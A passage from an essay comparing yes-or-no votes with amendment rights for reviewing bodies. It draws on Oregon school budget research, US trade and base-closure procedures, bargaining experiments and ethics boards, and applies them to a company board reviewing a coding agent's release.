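Massachusetts has a middle rule under which voters at a town meeting may amend an article, but only within the scope of its published wording. The moderator decides whether an amendment fits. Suppose the warrant announces a plan to rezone ten acres for shops. The moderator would ordinarily allow an amendment that reduced the area to six acres, because everyone affected had notice of the larger plan, but would ordinarily reject one that added five acres next door, because the neighbours may have stayed home believing the plan did not affect them.

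As in Connecticut, the drafter's wording affects how much voters can change. *Results of the Special Town Meeting* (DellaGiustina, 2016) records that a special town meeting in Sandisfield in June 2016 amended an article to cover "$21,500 or any other sum" for the town's unemployment fund. With a phrase like "any other sum", voters can change the amount, whereas a fixed figure might lead to an argument about scope. The meeting then approved $21,500 unanimously. Only 16 voters attended, fewer than at Bennington's deliberative session. The same people changed the article and passed it, but the rest of the town had no vote.

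For the coding agent, a scope rule would probably let the directors reduce the number of customers from 40,000 to 500. It would stop them from adding hospitals or government agencies that the proposal had not mentioned and the security team had therefore not considered. One of the better arguments for a yes-or-no rule is that a board might otherwise approve a product nobody has tested. A scope rule only partly answers this argument, because a different filter would arguably be within the scope of the proposal and still be untested.

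The rule would also do little to help a sponsor in the position of Exeter's 2016 petitioners, because the published subject was confidence in the official and the session kept to that subject.

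## Oregon school budgets: how much a drafter gains from a yes-or-no vote

A yes-or-no vote can let a drafter pass a larger budget than the voters want, and the drafter gains more when the fallback, the budget that applies if the vote fails, is worse for voters. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out this result in the 1970s and tested it on school budgets in Oregon, where a formula dating from 1916 gave districts very different fallbacks. Districts whose fallback seemed too low to keep the schools open proposed larger budgets, by an estimated 14 percent. Other parts of the evidence fit the theory less well.

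### The largest budget that passes

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a town that votes once on the size of a budget. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal. The drafter wants to spend as much as possible, knows what every voter wants, and is the only person who can make a proposal. If the proposal fails, the town gets a fallback budget that the drafter cannot change. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the town should spend more on its schools.

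Suppose the deciding voter, whose support gives a proposal its majority, has an ideal budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is 60. Rejecting a proposal would leave this voter 40 below the ideal, so the voter will accept anything up to 40 above it. The drafter proposes 140, and it passes. (At exactly 140 the voter is indifferent, and the model assumes a yes. A nervous drafter could propose 139.)

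Call the voter's ideal budget *m*, the fallback *q* and the proposal *x*, with *q* below *m*. The voter accepts a proposal above the ideal if it is no further from the ideal than the fallback is (*x* − *m* ≤ *m* − *q*), so the largest budget that passes is 2*m* − *q*. With an ideal of 100 and a fallback of 90, that is only 110.

| Fallback | Result of a yes-or-no vote | Result if the deciding voter can amend |
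|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 60 | 140 | 100 |
| 90 | 110 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 120, because no larger budget can pass and the drafter will not propose a smaller one | 100 |

These exact amounts hold only if the voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. A voter who minded overspending twice as much would accept no more than 120 when the fallback was 60. But the direction of the effect does not depend on this. Romer and Rosenthal proved that if the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, and the same taxes pay for either budget, lowering the fallback never reduces the budget that passes. Anyone who prefers 110 to a fallback of 90 must also prefer 90 to 60, so they will vote for 110 over 60.

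With a fallback of 60, a drafter whose preferred budget is between 60 and 140 can propose it and get it. The drafter doesn't have to want the largest possible budget to benefit. One who wants 120 can get it, and so can a frugal drafter who wants 70, since the deciding voter would rather have 70 than 60.

Voters still benefit more from a yes-or-no vote than from no vote, because a drafter who wanted 160 would have to stop at 140. In *Budget Referendums and Government Spending*, Feld and Matsusaka studied Swiss cantons from 1980 to 1998, many of which required voters to approve new spending programmes. They estimated that mandatory referendums reduced spending by 19 percent in the median canton. This large effect comes from comparing a yes-or-no vote with no required vote, so it does not show how much further spending would have fallen if voters could have amended the proposals.

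To illustrate the harm to voters, Romer and Rosenthal described a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size should not depend on the condition of the old one. But under a yes-or-no vote, the department can get approval for a more expensive bridge when the old one is worse. In their example with three voters, if the old bridge is bad enough, the new one is so expensive that all three would have preferred something cheaper.

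The same reasoning made Romer and Rosenthal sceptical of a bill that Congress was considering in 1976. To eliminate waste, the bill would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that if most members wanted to keep a programme, a fallback budget of zero could help the agency get a larger budget.

### Why Oregon suited a test

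An Oregon school district could raise local tax each year up to a limit without voter approval. The 1978 paper gives a simplified formula for this limit: a base related to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6 percent for each year since. A district with a base of $10,000 could therefore raise about $246,000 without a vote in 1971. A district with no base could raise nothing without a vote, and many districts had a fallback of zero.

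The fallback was useful because it did not depend on recent budgets, which partly reflect how much residents like to spend. Oregon's superintendents also could not change what their districts had spent in 1916.

Differences in the fallback between districts allowed a fairly clear test. If political competition gave the median voter the spending they wanted, the fallback should not have affected spending once researchers controlled for income and other influences on demand. If drafters had the power described in the model, districts with low fallbacks should have spent more. Voters had reason to take the threat of a low fallback seriously, because failed votes had closed schools in some districts for several months.

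Before the main tests, Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended the theory to a drafter who does not know who will turn out and can try again after a defeat. This drafter should start with a high proposal in the hope of a favourable turnout, then ask for somewhat less after each defeat. The voters in this version compare each proposal only with the fallback and ignore the possibility of a better offer later.

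### What the Oregon data showed

*Asymmetric information and agenda control* (Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) explained school spending significantly better by including the fallback than by assuming that districts spent what the median voter wanted. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) then analysed both proposals and votes in 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year. It adjusted for family income, students per family, and the extra tax a household would pay for each additional dollar spent per student.

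Districts whose fallback was just below about $211 per student proposed 14.3 percent more than districts just above that threshold. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 4 to 25 percent, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Ladha and colleagues interpreted the threshold as the minimum needed to keep schools open, but they inferred it from the spending data and did not check it against what schools cost to run.

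Above the threshold, the simple model predicts that proposals fall as the fallback rises, but they rose by nearly 2 percent for each 10 percent increase in the fallback. On these estimates, a district with a fallback of twice the threshold would have proposed about as much as one that could not open its schools without a successful vote. The 1979 theory allows for either direction when turnout is uncertain, so this part of the data is consistent with it but can do little to confirm it. Another possible explanation is that people in places that spent heavily on schools in 1916 still favored heavy spending in 1971, for reasons that income and family size did not capture.

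The votes offer some support for the model. The average first proposal got about 53.5 percent of the vote. A superintendent who proposed only what the median voter wanted should often have won more easily, because people who wanted to spend a little less would still have preferred the proposal to closed schools. Superintendents also seem to have judged their voters well. According to the estimates, asking for $50 too much per student would have reduced the expected yes vote to 44.6 percent, but a typical error was about $40 on an average proposal of $957.

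Voters, by contrast, appear to have misunderstood the fallback, the money a district would have if its levy failed. It included state aid, which averaged $229 per student. With this aid included, nearly every district was above the $211 threshold, but Ladha and colleagues found that districts spent as if voters were unaware of almost all of it. They estimated that the aid raised proposed spending by about 30 percent, twice the effect of being below the threshold, because voters did not insist on lower local taxes in return. Much of the drafters' advantage may therefore have come from voters' ignorance, although the researchers inferred this ignorance from budgets rather than by asking voters.

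A drafter may know much more than the reviewers about what would happen after a rejection. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, analysed an extreme case in which only the drafter knows. Voters can then infer something about that outcome from the proposal, so they have to consider why the drafter chose it.

### Later tests

Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts used low fallbacks and the threat of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted. But these districts also used state aid to replace local property tax almost dollar for dollar, whereas Ladha and colleagues had found that aid added to spending. Voters' ignorance of state aid may have mattered less in large districts, or it may have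 declined by the 1980s.

District size mattered in New York too. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined budget votes in 544 districts there for the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like the drafter in the model, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

The most convincing test came when Oregon changed the fallback. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in dollars if voters rejected its proposal. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that this change sharply limited drafters' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. A district's taste for spending is unlikely to have changed suddenly in 1987, so this result is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, although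 other statewide changes in those years could have contributed.

The safety net reduced the drafters' power without letting voters amend anything. It did not last long enough for anyone to observe its effects over decades. In 1990 Oregon passed Measure 5, which capped local property taxes and changed how the state financed its schools (Education Week, 2003).

### Trying again after a defeat

A drafter who is unsure what voters will accept has to ask for less or risk losing. Suppose the fallback budget is 60 and the deciding voter's ideal is equally likely to be 90 or 100. A proposal of 140 would pass half the time, for an average budget of 100, while a proposal of 120 would always pass. A drafter who wants the largest average budget will choose 120. If the voter's ideal is 100, the budget will be 20 lower than if the drafter had known that.

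If a second vote is possible, the drafter could try 140 first and propose 120 only if it failed. But a voter who expected this would have a reason to reject 140 even if it were slightly better than the fallback.

Oregon school districts conceded little after voters rejected a budget. Of the 111 districts in the 1971 sample, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. The average request in these 42 districts fell from $985 per student to $973, a far smaller concession than Granby's voters won in 2026.

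Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that drafters learned from their defeats, or that they planned the declining series of proposals that the 1979 theory predicted. Only 42 districts held a second vote, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Drafters may also have expected a friendlier electorate at the next vote. Turnout was usually higher when a budget passed than at the first attempt, and some people who had voted no may have changed their minds as closure became more likely. Ladha and colleagues cite a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. Repeated voting can therefore help a drafter who concedes nothing, if voters fear the fallback more as time passes.

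In theory, patient reviewers could do much better. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) analysed a drafter who can keep making proposals indefinitely, still on a single policy dimension such as a budget. The drafter does not know the reviewer's ideal policy and cannot make a binding promise to stop compromising. Neither side loses much by waiting.

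These assumptions allow at least two very different results. In one, the reviewer expects the drafter to compromise after each refusal and so keeps refusing. The drafter quickly lowers its proposals until the reviewer gets roughly the policy it considers ideal, unless that ideal is extreme. The economist Ronald Coase described a similar problem for a seller whose customers know that the price will soon come down.

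In the other result, the drafter avoids this trap by starting with a very modest proposal. Suppose the fallback is 0, the drafter wants 100, and the reviewer is either reluctant, with an ideal of 35, or keen, with an ideal of 60. A reluctant reviewer would accept up to 70. If the drafter starts at 100, a keen reviewer will refuse, expecting the drafter to come down to 70 to satisfy a reluctant one. So the drafter starts at about 20. A reluctant reviewer accepts this, because the drafter will ask for 100 next if it is refused. A keen reviewer is willing to refuse, because 20 and 100 are equally far from 60. After a refusal, the drafter knows the reviewer is keen and can insist on 100. If there is a three in four chance that the reviewer is keen, the drafter gets about 80 on average, compared with 70 from a proposal that either reviewer would accept.

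Ali, Kartik and Kleiner show that, under some further conditions on preferences, the drafter can do almost as well in this way as if it could commit to a strategy in advance. The result depends on what each side expects of the other, which they describe as a matter of norms. A reviewing body may therefore get much less from the same right of refusal if drafters expect it to give in than if they expect it to hold out.

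The analysis also covers a committee that decides by majority vote, provided the members know one another's preferences and the drafter learns only whether a proposal passed. Oregon's school budget votes are an imperfect test of the analysis because superintendents saw the vote totals and the law limited the number of votes each year.

### Rival drafters and promises to refuse

A second drafter would be a more direct check. If one drafter proposed 140 and a rival proposed 130, a voter with an ideal of 100 would choose 130. The first drafter would then have to offer something closer to 100, and the competition could continue until one of them proposed 100, at which point the fallback would no longer matter.

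Competing proposals work best when the drafters want different things and know what voters will accept. Two proposals from the same department might be nearly identical, such as 140 and 139. *Political resource allocation: Benefits and costs of voter initiatives* cites earlier research suggesting that letting citizens propose laws brings policy closer to the median voter's ideal. In the article's own model, however, the effect depends on how badly officials represent voters and how uncertain voters' preferences are.

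The voter with an ideal of 100 could also gain by making a binding promise to reject anything higher. The drafter would then propose 100, since that is still much better for the drafter than 60. But the promise is hard to keep, because if the drafter proposes 130 anyway and there will be no further vote, the voter is better off accepting it.

Thousands of voters can hardly bind themselves in this way, but a small board might be able to. It could publish standards for what it will approve, and its members might stick to them to avoid having to explain exceptions. The board would then set some of the terms in advance, which would give it much of the benefit of a right to amend.

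### Deadlines and proposals with several parts

A drafter can be much more powerful when a proposal covers several issues rather than one number, because the drafter can win over different majorities with different combinations of policies. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a drafter who makes every proposal over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, members choose between the new proposal and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences and looks ahead, and the drafter cannot commit to future proposals.

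Under these assumptions, the drafter gets its favourite policy, or very nearly, if there are enough rounds and if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both the drafter and a majority prefer. This is true whatever the initial fallback is. The paper gives an example with four policies and three voters.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | W | X | Y | Z |
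| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The fallback is Z. With one round, the drafter can get Y, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it to Z. With two rounds, the drafter can get X. With three, the drafter can get W, even though all three voters prefer Z to W.

To get W, the drafter can begin by proposing Y. The voters can foresee that accepting Y will eventually lead to W, while rejecting it will lead to X, since the drafter will have two rounds left. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept. The voters could keep Z by rejecting everything, but they cannot rely on one another to do so, because if Z were still the default in the last round, voters 2 and 3 would abandon it for Y.

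Preferences like these are common in theory when policies have several parts. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that the condition almost always holds if there are at least three dimensions and members judge a policy by its distance from their ideal. It also holds if the drafter can combine any policy with money or favours and no single member has a veto. Three rounds are then enough under majority rule, and five would be enough if a proposal needed four votes out of five.

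By contrast, the condition does not hold when the vote is on a single number, such as a budget. Once voters whose ideal budget is 100 have accepted 140, the drafter wants only increases and the majority wants only cuts, so further rounds gain the drafter nothing. The drafter could then benefit from adding other issues to the proposal, including ones that seemed settled.

Deadlines also help the drafter. When the drafter offers X in the last round, voters don't have to fear that it will then replace X with W. If proposals could continue indefinitely, the drafter in the example would get only Y. More generally, a drafter in this model never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single vote, and sometimes does worse, so it has an incentive to create a deadline where none exists.

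The paper finds that the drafter is equally powerful under closed and open rules. But under the paper's open rule, members cannot propose changes. The drafter makes all the proposals and can also ask members to adopt the current default and finish. The result is therefore not evidence against free amendment, which would let members make proposals too.

The model describes an extreme case. Real committee members seldom know one another's preferences exactly or calculate three votes ahead, and they can agree to vote as a bloc. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues leave open how much a bloc would weaken the drafter. Still, their work gives reason to doubt that reviewers are safer with a complicated proposal because they have more to bargain over. The coding-agent proposal would have more than enough dimensions for the model.

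### When the model fits a reviewing body

The basic model applies to a reviewing body only if the drafter wants something different from the reviewers. A superintendent who wants the same budget as the median voter will propose it, however bad the fallback is. Elections may encourage school boards to propose that budget, since voters can remove a board that asks for too much. But Romer and Rosenthal noted that the people willing to spend time and money running for a school board may be those who care most about the schools, and that they may face little competition from others.

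There must also be only one drafter at a time. Reviewers may still face a single drafter in practice if they have the right to make a rival proposal but are not prepared to write one. Wilton's voters, similarly, had a right to amend but did not use it.

Finally, the reviewers must dislike what happens if they vote no. Oregon voters were in a much weaker position when they thought a no vote would close the schools than when it meant keeping last year's budget. For a body that reviews new products, rejection often means nothing changes, which cautious members may find acceptable. A drafter would then gain little from a yes-or-no vote unless something made rejection less acceptable, such as a signed contract or a launch date the drafter had already announced.

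## The US Congress: trade agreements and base closures voted on without amendment

Congress can normally amend the bills it votes on, but it has sometimes agreed in advance not to. For trade agreements, it promised presidents a yes-or-no vote by a deadline. For military base closures, it let an independent commission's list take effect unless Congress rejected all of it. These laws are the best evidence for barring amendment, because they dealt with proposals that most members might support as a whole but would amend piece by piece if they could. In both cases, though, someone could still change the text before it reached Congress for a decision.

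### How a package falls apart

Suppose a legislature has five members, each with one military base in their district. Closing a base saves the country $10 million a year, which all five districts share equally, but costs the surrounding district $7 million. A list closing all five bases would give each district $10 million in savings and cost it $7 million, so every member would vote for the list.

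But each member would rather keep their own base. Striking it from the list would spare the district a $7 million loss and cost it only $2 million in savings. If all five members could do this, no base would close and nobody would gain.

An amendment usually needs a majority, and the other four members would each lose $2 million by sparing a colleague's base. But three members could agree to spare one another's bases. Each of their districts would then gain $4 million instead of $3 million, while the other two would lose $3 million each, and the country's total gain would fall from $15 million to $6 million. Members who do not know whether they will be among the three have a good reason to accept a vote on the whole list.

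Trade agreements have a similar problem, except that a foreign government can also withdraw. Suppose the United States agrees to cut its tariff on textiles, and another country agrees to buy more American beef. If members from textile districts remove the tariff cut, the other government has no reason to keep its promise about beef, and members from farming districts may then turn against the agreement.

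The argument is weaker for a release board, because directors do not represent separate districts. The nearest parallel is a compromise between departments. If the security team accepted 40,000 customers for the coding agent in return for a strict filter, and the directors then relaxed the filter, the team would have less reason to compromise next time.

### The vote on a trade agreement

The Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign trade. From 1934, Congress let presidents negotiate and carry out tariff cuts within set limits. By the 1970s, negotiators were more concerned with other trade barriers, such as health standards, and removing those often meant changing American law. The Trade Act of 1974 therefore created a special procedure for implementing bills, which make the legal changes an agreement requires. A president can use this procedure only while Congress has granted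 what is now called trade promotion authority.

Congress made the most recent grant in 2015, and the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* describes the steps it required. The president had to notify Congress 90 days before starting negotiations and again 90 days before signing, and had to publish the text at least 60 days before signing. The agreement had to make progress towards objectives that Congress had listed. The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, then reported on the likely economic effects, so Congress did not have to rely on the drafter for all its information.

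The president submitted the implementing bill, which could make only those changes to the law that were "strictly necessary or appropriate". There was no deadline for submitting it, but once it arrived, committees had 45 days of session to consider it before it went to the full chamber automatically. Each chamber then had 15 days of session to vote, with no amendments and at most 20 hours of debate. A simple majority was enough, even in the Senate, where opponents can usually delay a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate.

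The deadline was another reason to bar amendment. If the House and Senate had passed different versions, they would have had to agree on one, and Congress has never found a way to force such agreement by a fixed date. A single-chamber release board does not have this problem.

If Congress voted no, existing law stayed in place, which was usually a tolerable fallback, unlike the school closures that gave Oregon's superintendents so much power over voters. But a president can sometimes make the fallback worse. While Congress was considering a replacement for NAFTA, the old trade pact with Canada and Mexico, President Trump threatened to withdraw from NAFTA.

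### Amendments before submission

Congress found a way to amend trade agreement bills before the president formally submits them. In a "mock markup", the House and Senate committees responsible for trade debate and adopt amendments to a draft bill, as they would to a submitted bill in a regular markup. Administration officials are often in the room. The committees then send the result to the president.

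The president can ignore it, but the committees have some leverage. Under the 2015 law, they could propose a resolution to withdraw the special procedure if the president had not consulted Congress properly or the agreement did not advance the listed objectives. Each chamber could also set the procedure aside under its own rules. The bill would then be open to amendment and longer debate. A release board could copy this by promising the head of product a yes-or-no vote only if the security team and the directors had seen the proposal early enough to comment.

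A mock markup changes the implementing bill, but changing the agreement itself requires renegotiating with the other governments. This happened with the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA. The three countries signed it in November 2018, but Democrats, who took control of the House soon afterwards, wanted changes before they would hold a vote. In December 2019, the governments agreed on a revised text that, among other changes, strengthened the enforcement of labour rights and dropped a guarantee of ten years' data protection for biologic drugs. Congress then approved the revised agreement without amendment.

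The agreement survived substantial changes, which is evidence against the strongest version of the unravelling argument. But a few leaders negotiated those changes with the administration, and the other two governments accepted them. Individual members of Congress could not each alter a part. A reviewing body may be able to reopen a package safely if one person bargains on its behalf.

The informal route made the process harder to follow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022), Congress did not receive the revised text before the bill was introduced and held no mock markup, which would have allowed a public review. Anyone who looked only at the final vote would have seen Congress accept the president's proposal unchanged, although the House had forced the president to rewrite it.

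By the end of 2022, Congress had approved every agreement submitted under the procedure. Mock markups and renegotiation had already removed some of what members disliked, so this record doesn't establish that they were powerless. Presidents could also hold back an agreement that seemed likely to fail. Barack Obama's administration signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, in 2016 but never submitted it.

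### What happened when the authority lapsed

Trade promotion authority expired on 1 July 2021, and Congress has not renewed it. Congress has approved 17 trade agreements since 1979, all but one under this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. Scripps News' *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations* (2026) reports that the United States declined to extend the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement automatically when it came up for renewal in July 2026. If a revised version required new legislation, Congress would now consider it under ordinary rules, which allow amendment.

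Since the lapse, presidents have relied more on trade agreements that they can make without a vote in Congress, even though the lapse in theory gave Congress more power over trade agreements. LeClercq (2026), in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy*, argues that Congress gave up its main say in trade negotiations by letting the authority lapse. LeClercq, who worked on labour issues at the US trade office during Trump's first term, says the result has been rushed deals with unrealistic commitments, citing a 2025 agreement with Cambodia that took only months to negotiate.

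LeClercq is arguing for a different trade policy, and presidents might have acted alone anyway. But the example suggests a risk for a release board that insists on an unrestricted right to amend. If the head of product can avoid the board by calling a launch a "preview" or an "update", the directors may get no vote. Their power to amend is of little use unless the company also defines which releases need approval.

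### The base-closure list

Closing military bases became very difficult after 1977, when Congress required long assessments that opponents could challenge in court. In 1988 Congress created a new process, which it used for five rounds of closures, the last in 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) describes how this process worked.

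The defence secretary sent a list of proposed closures to an independent commission, which held public hearings. The commission could remove bases from the list, change what would happen to them, or add others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*. The president could then accept the whole list or return it to the commission. If the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a joint resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days.

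Inaction by Congress therefore counted as approval, as it did for Bloomfield's budget. Rejecting a list was hard because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, and the president had already accepted the list. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a list could take effect even if most members of the House and Senate wanted to reject it.

The law did protect opponents in one respect, by setting deadlines so that a committee could not prevent a vote by failing to act on a resolution of disapproval. House members introduced two identical resolutions against the 2005 list (U.S. House of Representatives, 2005), but Congress enacted neither.

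The process achieved its immediate purpose. The five rounds listed 424 bases or parts of bases for closure or reorganisation, and each round cut the military's infrastructure by about 5 percent on average, measured by replacement cost. The end of the Cold War probably made the first four rounds easier, since the armed forces were shrinking. Even so, closures had almost stopped under the previous rules.

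It is much less clear whether the closures saved as much as promised. The Defense Department has estimated savings of $12 billion a year, but in 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, thought the estimate was probably no longer valid. It also found that the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion through 2020, about 50 percent more than the commissions first estimated.

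A whole-list vote cannot stop the drafter from choosing an unfair list. In the five-district example, a defence secretary could propose closing only the two bases in political opponents' districts, and the other three members would gain by voting yes. The independent commission guarded against this because it could rewrite the list. It could also challenge the department's figures, as the 2005 commission did when it called the department's estimate of $49 billion in savings over 20 years "vastly overestimated".

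The process is therefore an odd precedent for a release board that can only vote yes or no. Members of Congress, who each had a local interest to protect, could not amend the list of closures, but the commission set up to study the whole list could. A release board is in some ways more like the commission. If the board could not amend proposals, a proposal might go from the head of product to launch without anyone independent being able to change it.

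Congress has also been unwilling to bind itself again. The authority for base closure rounds expired in 2006. The Defense Department asked for another round in every annual budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time.

### Giving the drafter a reason to investigate

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, give another reason to bar amendment. Legislatures rely on committees to find out what a policy would do. If the full legislature rewrites a committee's proposals, the committee has less reason to do the research and more reason to be vague about what it found.

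A budget example illustrates their model. A legislature has to fund a project that could cost anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely, and it wants to spend exactly what the project costs. The committee always wants to spend 10 more, and it can learn the true cost at some expense to itself. The legislature can see whether the committee has investigated but not what it learned. Without an investigation, the legislature would budget 50, which is also the fallback.

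Under free amendment, a committee that revealed the true cost would get exactly that amount, which is 10 less than it wants. It therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the legislature has a reason not to believe it. The most the committee can credibly convey is whether the cost is above or below 30. The legislature then budgets 65 or 15. (If the cost is exactly 30, the committee wants 40, which is equally far from 65 and 15, so it gains nothing by lying about which side of the line it is on.)

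Under a yes-or-no rule, the committee can get some of what it wants by revealing more about the project's cost. If the project costs 20, the committee proposes 30. The legislature accepts because 30 is closer to 20 than the fallback budget of 50 is. It can work out from the proposal that the project costs 20 and would like to cut the budget to that amount, but the rule doesn't allow amendments. If the project costs 90, the committee proposes 100, which also passes. The legislature learns less when the cost is between 40 and 80, because the committee either leaves the fallback in place or proposes 90.

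| | Typical gap between the budget and the true cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody investigates | 29 |
| The committee investigates, free amendment | 18 |
| The committee investigates, yes-or-no vote | 12 |

These figures are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large errors. Under the yes-or-no rule, the legislature overspends by 10 in many cases, but it avoids enough large mistakes that its average error is still lower. The committee also has more reason to investigate. By the model's formulas, it would accept a research cost about two-thirds higher than under free amendment.

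The formulas imply that a yes-or-no rule is at least as good for the legislature as free amendment when the committee's aims differ from the legislature's by less than about 16 percent of the range of uncertainty, or 16 in this example. When the difference is between about 16 and 20, the rule is better only if the committee would not investigate without it. Above about 20, the legislature should keep free amendment.

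The upper limit is only a rough guide. If the fallback is what the legislature would have chosen without any information, the legislature can reject every proposal and be no worse off than if nobody had investigated. If the fallback is much worse than that, the committee can demand more, as in Romer and Rosenthal's theory.

Data from the House fit the idea that legislatures are warier of drafters whose aims are far from their own. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found that bills from more biased sponsors were less likely to reach the floor under a closed rule. This is only a correlation, and party leaders may have had other reasons for choosing the rule.

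The model also assumes that research is not too expensive, that only the committee can do it, and that the legislature will stick to the no-amendment rule after seeing the proposal. The second assumption often fails inside a company. If the directors want outside testers to spend six weeks on the coding agent's filter instead of two, they may be able to order the test or hire the testers themselves. They would not need to give up their power to amend to encourage the head of product to arrange the test. The argument for giving up amendment is stronger for knowledge that is hard to get by ordering a test, such as an engineer's suspicion that the filter will fail on a particular kind of request.

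### Two laboratory experiments

In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2003), groups of five students divided $25 by majority vote. A die roll determined whose proposal the group considered. Under the closed rule, the group voted on it immediately. Under the open rule, a second randomly chosen member could either send it to a vote or offer an amendment, in which case the group chose between the two versions. Whenever a proposal failed or someone amended it, the money shrank by 20 percent before bargaining continued. There were four sessions under each rule, with 15 rounds of bargaining planned per session.

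Groups reached agreement faster under the closed rule but divided the money less equally. Fréchette and colleagues reported in a 2002 draft that groups accepted 96 percent of first proposals under the closed rule, compared with about 75 percent under the open rule. In the last five rounds of bargaining, when participants had some experience, proposers gave themselves an average of $9 to $10 under the closed rule and $6 to $7 under the open rule. The two members who were offered least got a combined $3.29 under the closed rule and $7.06 under the open rule.

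Proposers under the closed rule had learned that they needed only two other votes. In those last five rounds, about 65 percent of their proposals offered the two worst-off members no more than $2 in total, compared with 4 percent under the open rule. But proposers still took less than the theory predicted, partly because participants always rejected first-round offers below $4. Voters who could not amend a proposal could still limit the proposer's share by rejecting it.

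This experiment is good evidence that the rule itself changes who benefits, because the researchers assigned the rule and kept the rest of the setting much the same. The experiment cannot test Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument, because everyone knew exactly how much money there was and nobody had any expertise to share.

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, ran an experiment with 320 students in Hong Kong. In the main version, two informed members saw a number between 0 and 100, and a third person, who could not see it, tried to choose a decision as close to it as possible. One informed member wanted a decision 10 points above the number, and the other wanted one 10 points below it. In other sessions, they wanted decisions 20 points above and below. The students played 30 rounds, and the members of each group changed between rounds.

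Under free amendment, both informed members sent recommendations and the third person could choose any number. Under the closed rule, the third person heard from the second member but had to choose between the first member's proposal and a fixed fallback. This version is based on a theory Gilligan and Krehbiel published in 1989, which predicts that the third person will learn more under the closed rule but that decisions will move towards the first member's preference.

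The second prediction held, but the first did not. The closed rule favoured the drafter without making decisions better informed, so the third person did better under free amendment, at least when the informed members' biases were small. Larger biases made decisions worse under both rules. The informed members were given their information, so the experiment did not test whether a yes-or-no rule encourages a drafter to investigate.

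Under free amendment, the researchers found no significant difference between having one adviser and having two opposing ones, though they had also expected two to be more useful. People with one adviser tended to follow the recommendation, which was biased but still related to the truth. People with two conflicting recommendations often ignored both and chose a number near 50. Directors who hear one figure from the head of product and another from the security team could make the same mistake, even if they can amend the proposal.

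## Ethics boards, drug regulators and AI licensing bills: reviewers who can set conditions

Reviewers of medical research and new drugs in the United States can approve a proposal, reject it, or name what is wrong with it and leave the applicant to fix it. This third option removes much of the advantage that a drafter has under a yes-or-no rule, because the reviewers don't have to choose between the draft and nothing. The main drawbacks are delay and the reviewers' tendency to ask for changes that hardly matter. Three AI bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would give a federal regulator some of the same powers over model releases.

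### One study before an ethics board

Universities and hospitals use institutional review boards, usually called ethics boards, to review research on people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. The drug-trial version of the rule, published on eCFR, gives boards the same three options.

Suppose a doctor wants to test a sleeping pill at twice the usual dose on 200 people with insomnia. Nine of the ethics board's 15 members attend the meeting, enough for the required majority. At least one of the nine must be someone whose main concerns are not scientific. Five of them must vote for the study for it to be approved.

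The members want the doctor to exclude people with sleep apnoea, whose breathing already stops at times during the night. They also want the consent form to warn participants not to drive the next morning, and the doctor to explain why the study needs a double dose.

The board can approve the study on condition that the doctor makes the first two changes. Under 2010 guidance from the federal Office for Human Research Protections, the board's chair, or someone else the board designates, can check the revised documents without another vote. But the answer to the third request could change the members' view of whether the risk is reasonable, so the protocol has to come back to a full meeting before they can approve the study.

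A release board could divide its requests in the same way. Anyone can check whether the coding agent's logs are now kept for 90 days. But if the directors ask why outside testers had only two weeks with the filter, they need to hear the answer before they vote. The ethics boards' procedure also addresses the main weakness of conditional approval, because the person who checks the changes acts for the board, not the applicant.

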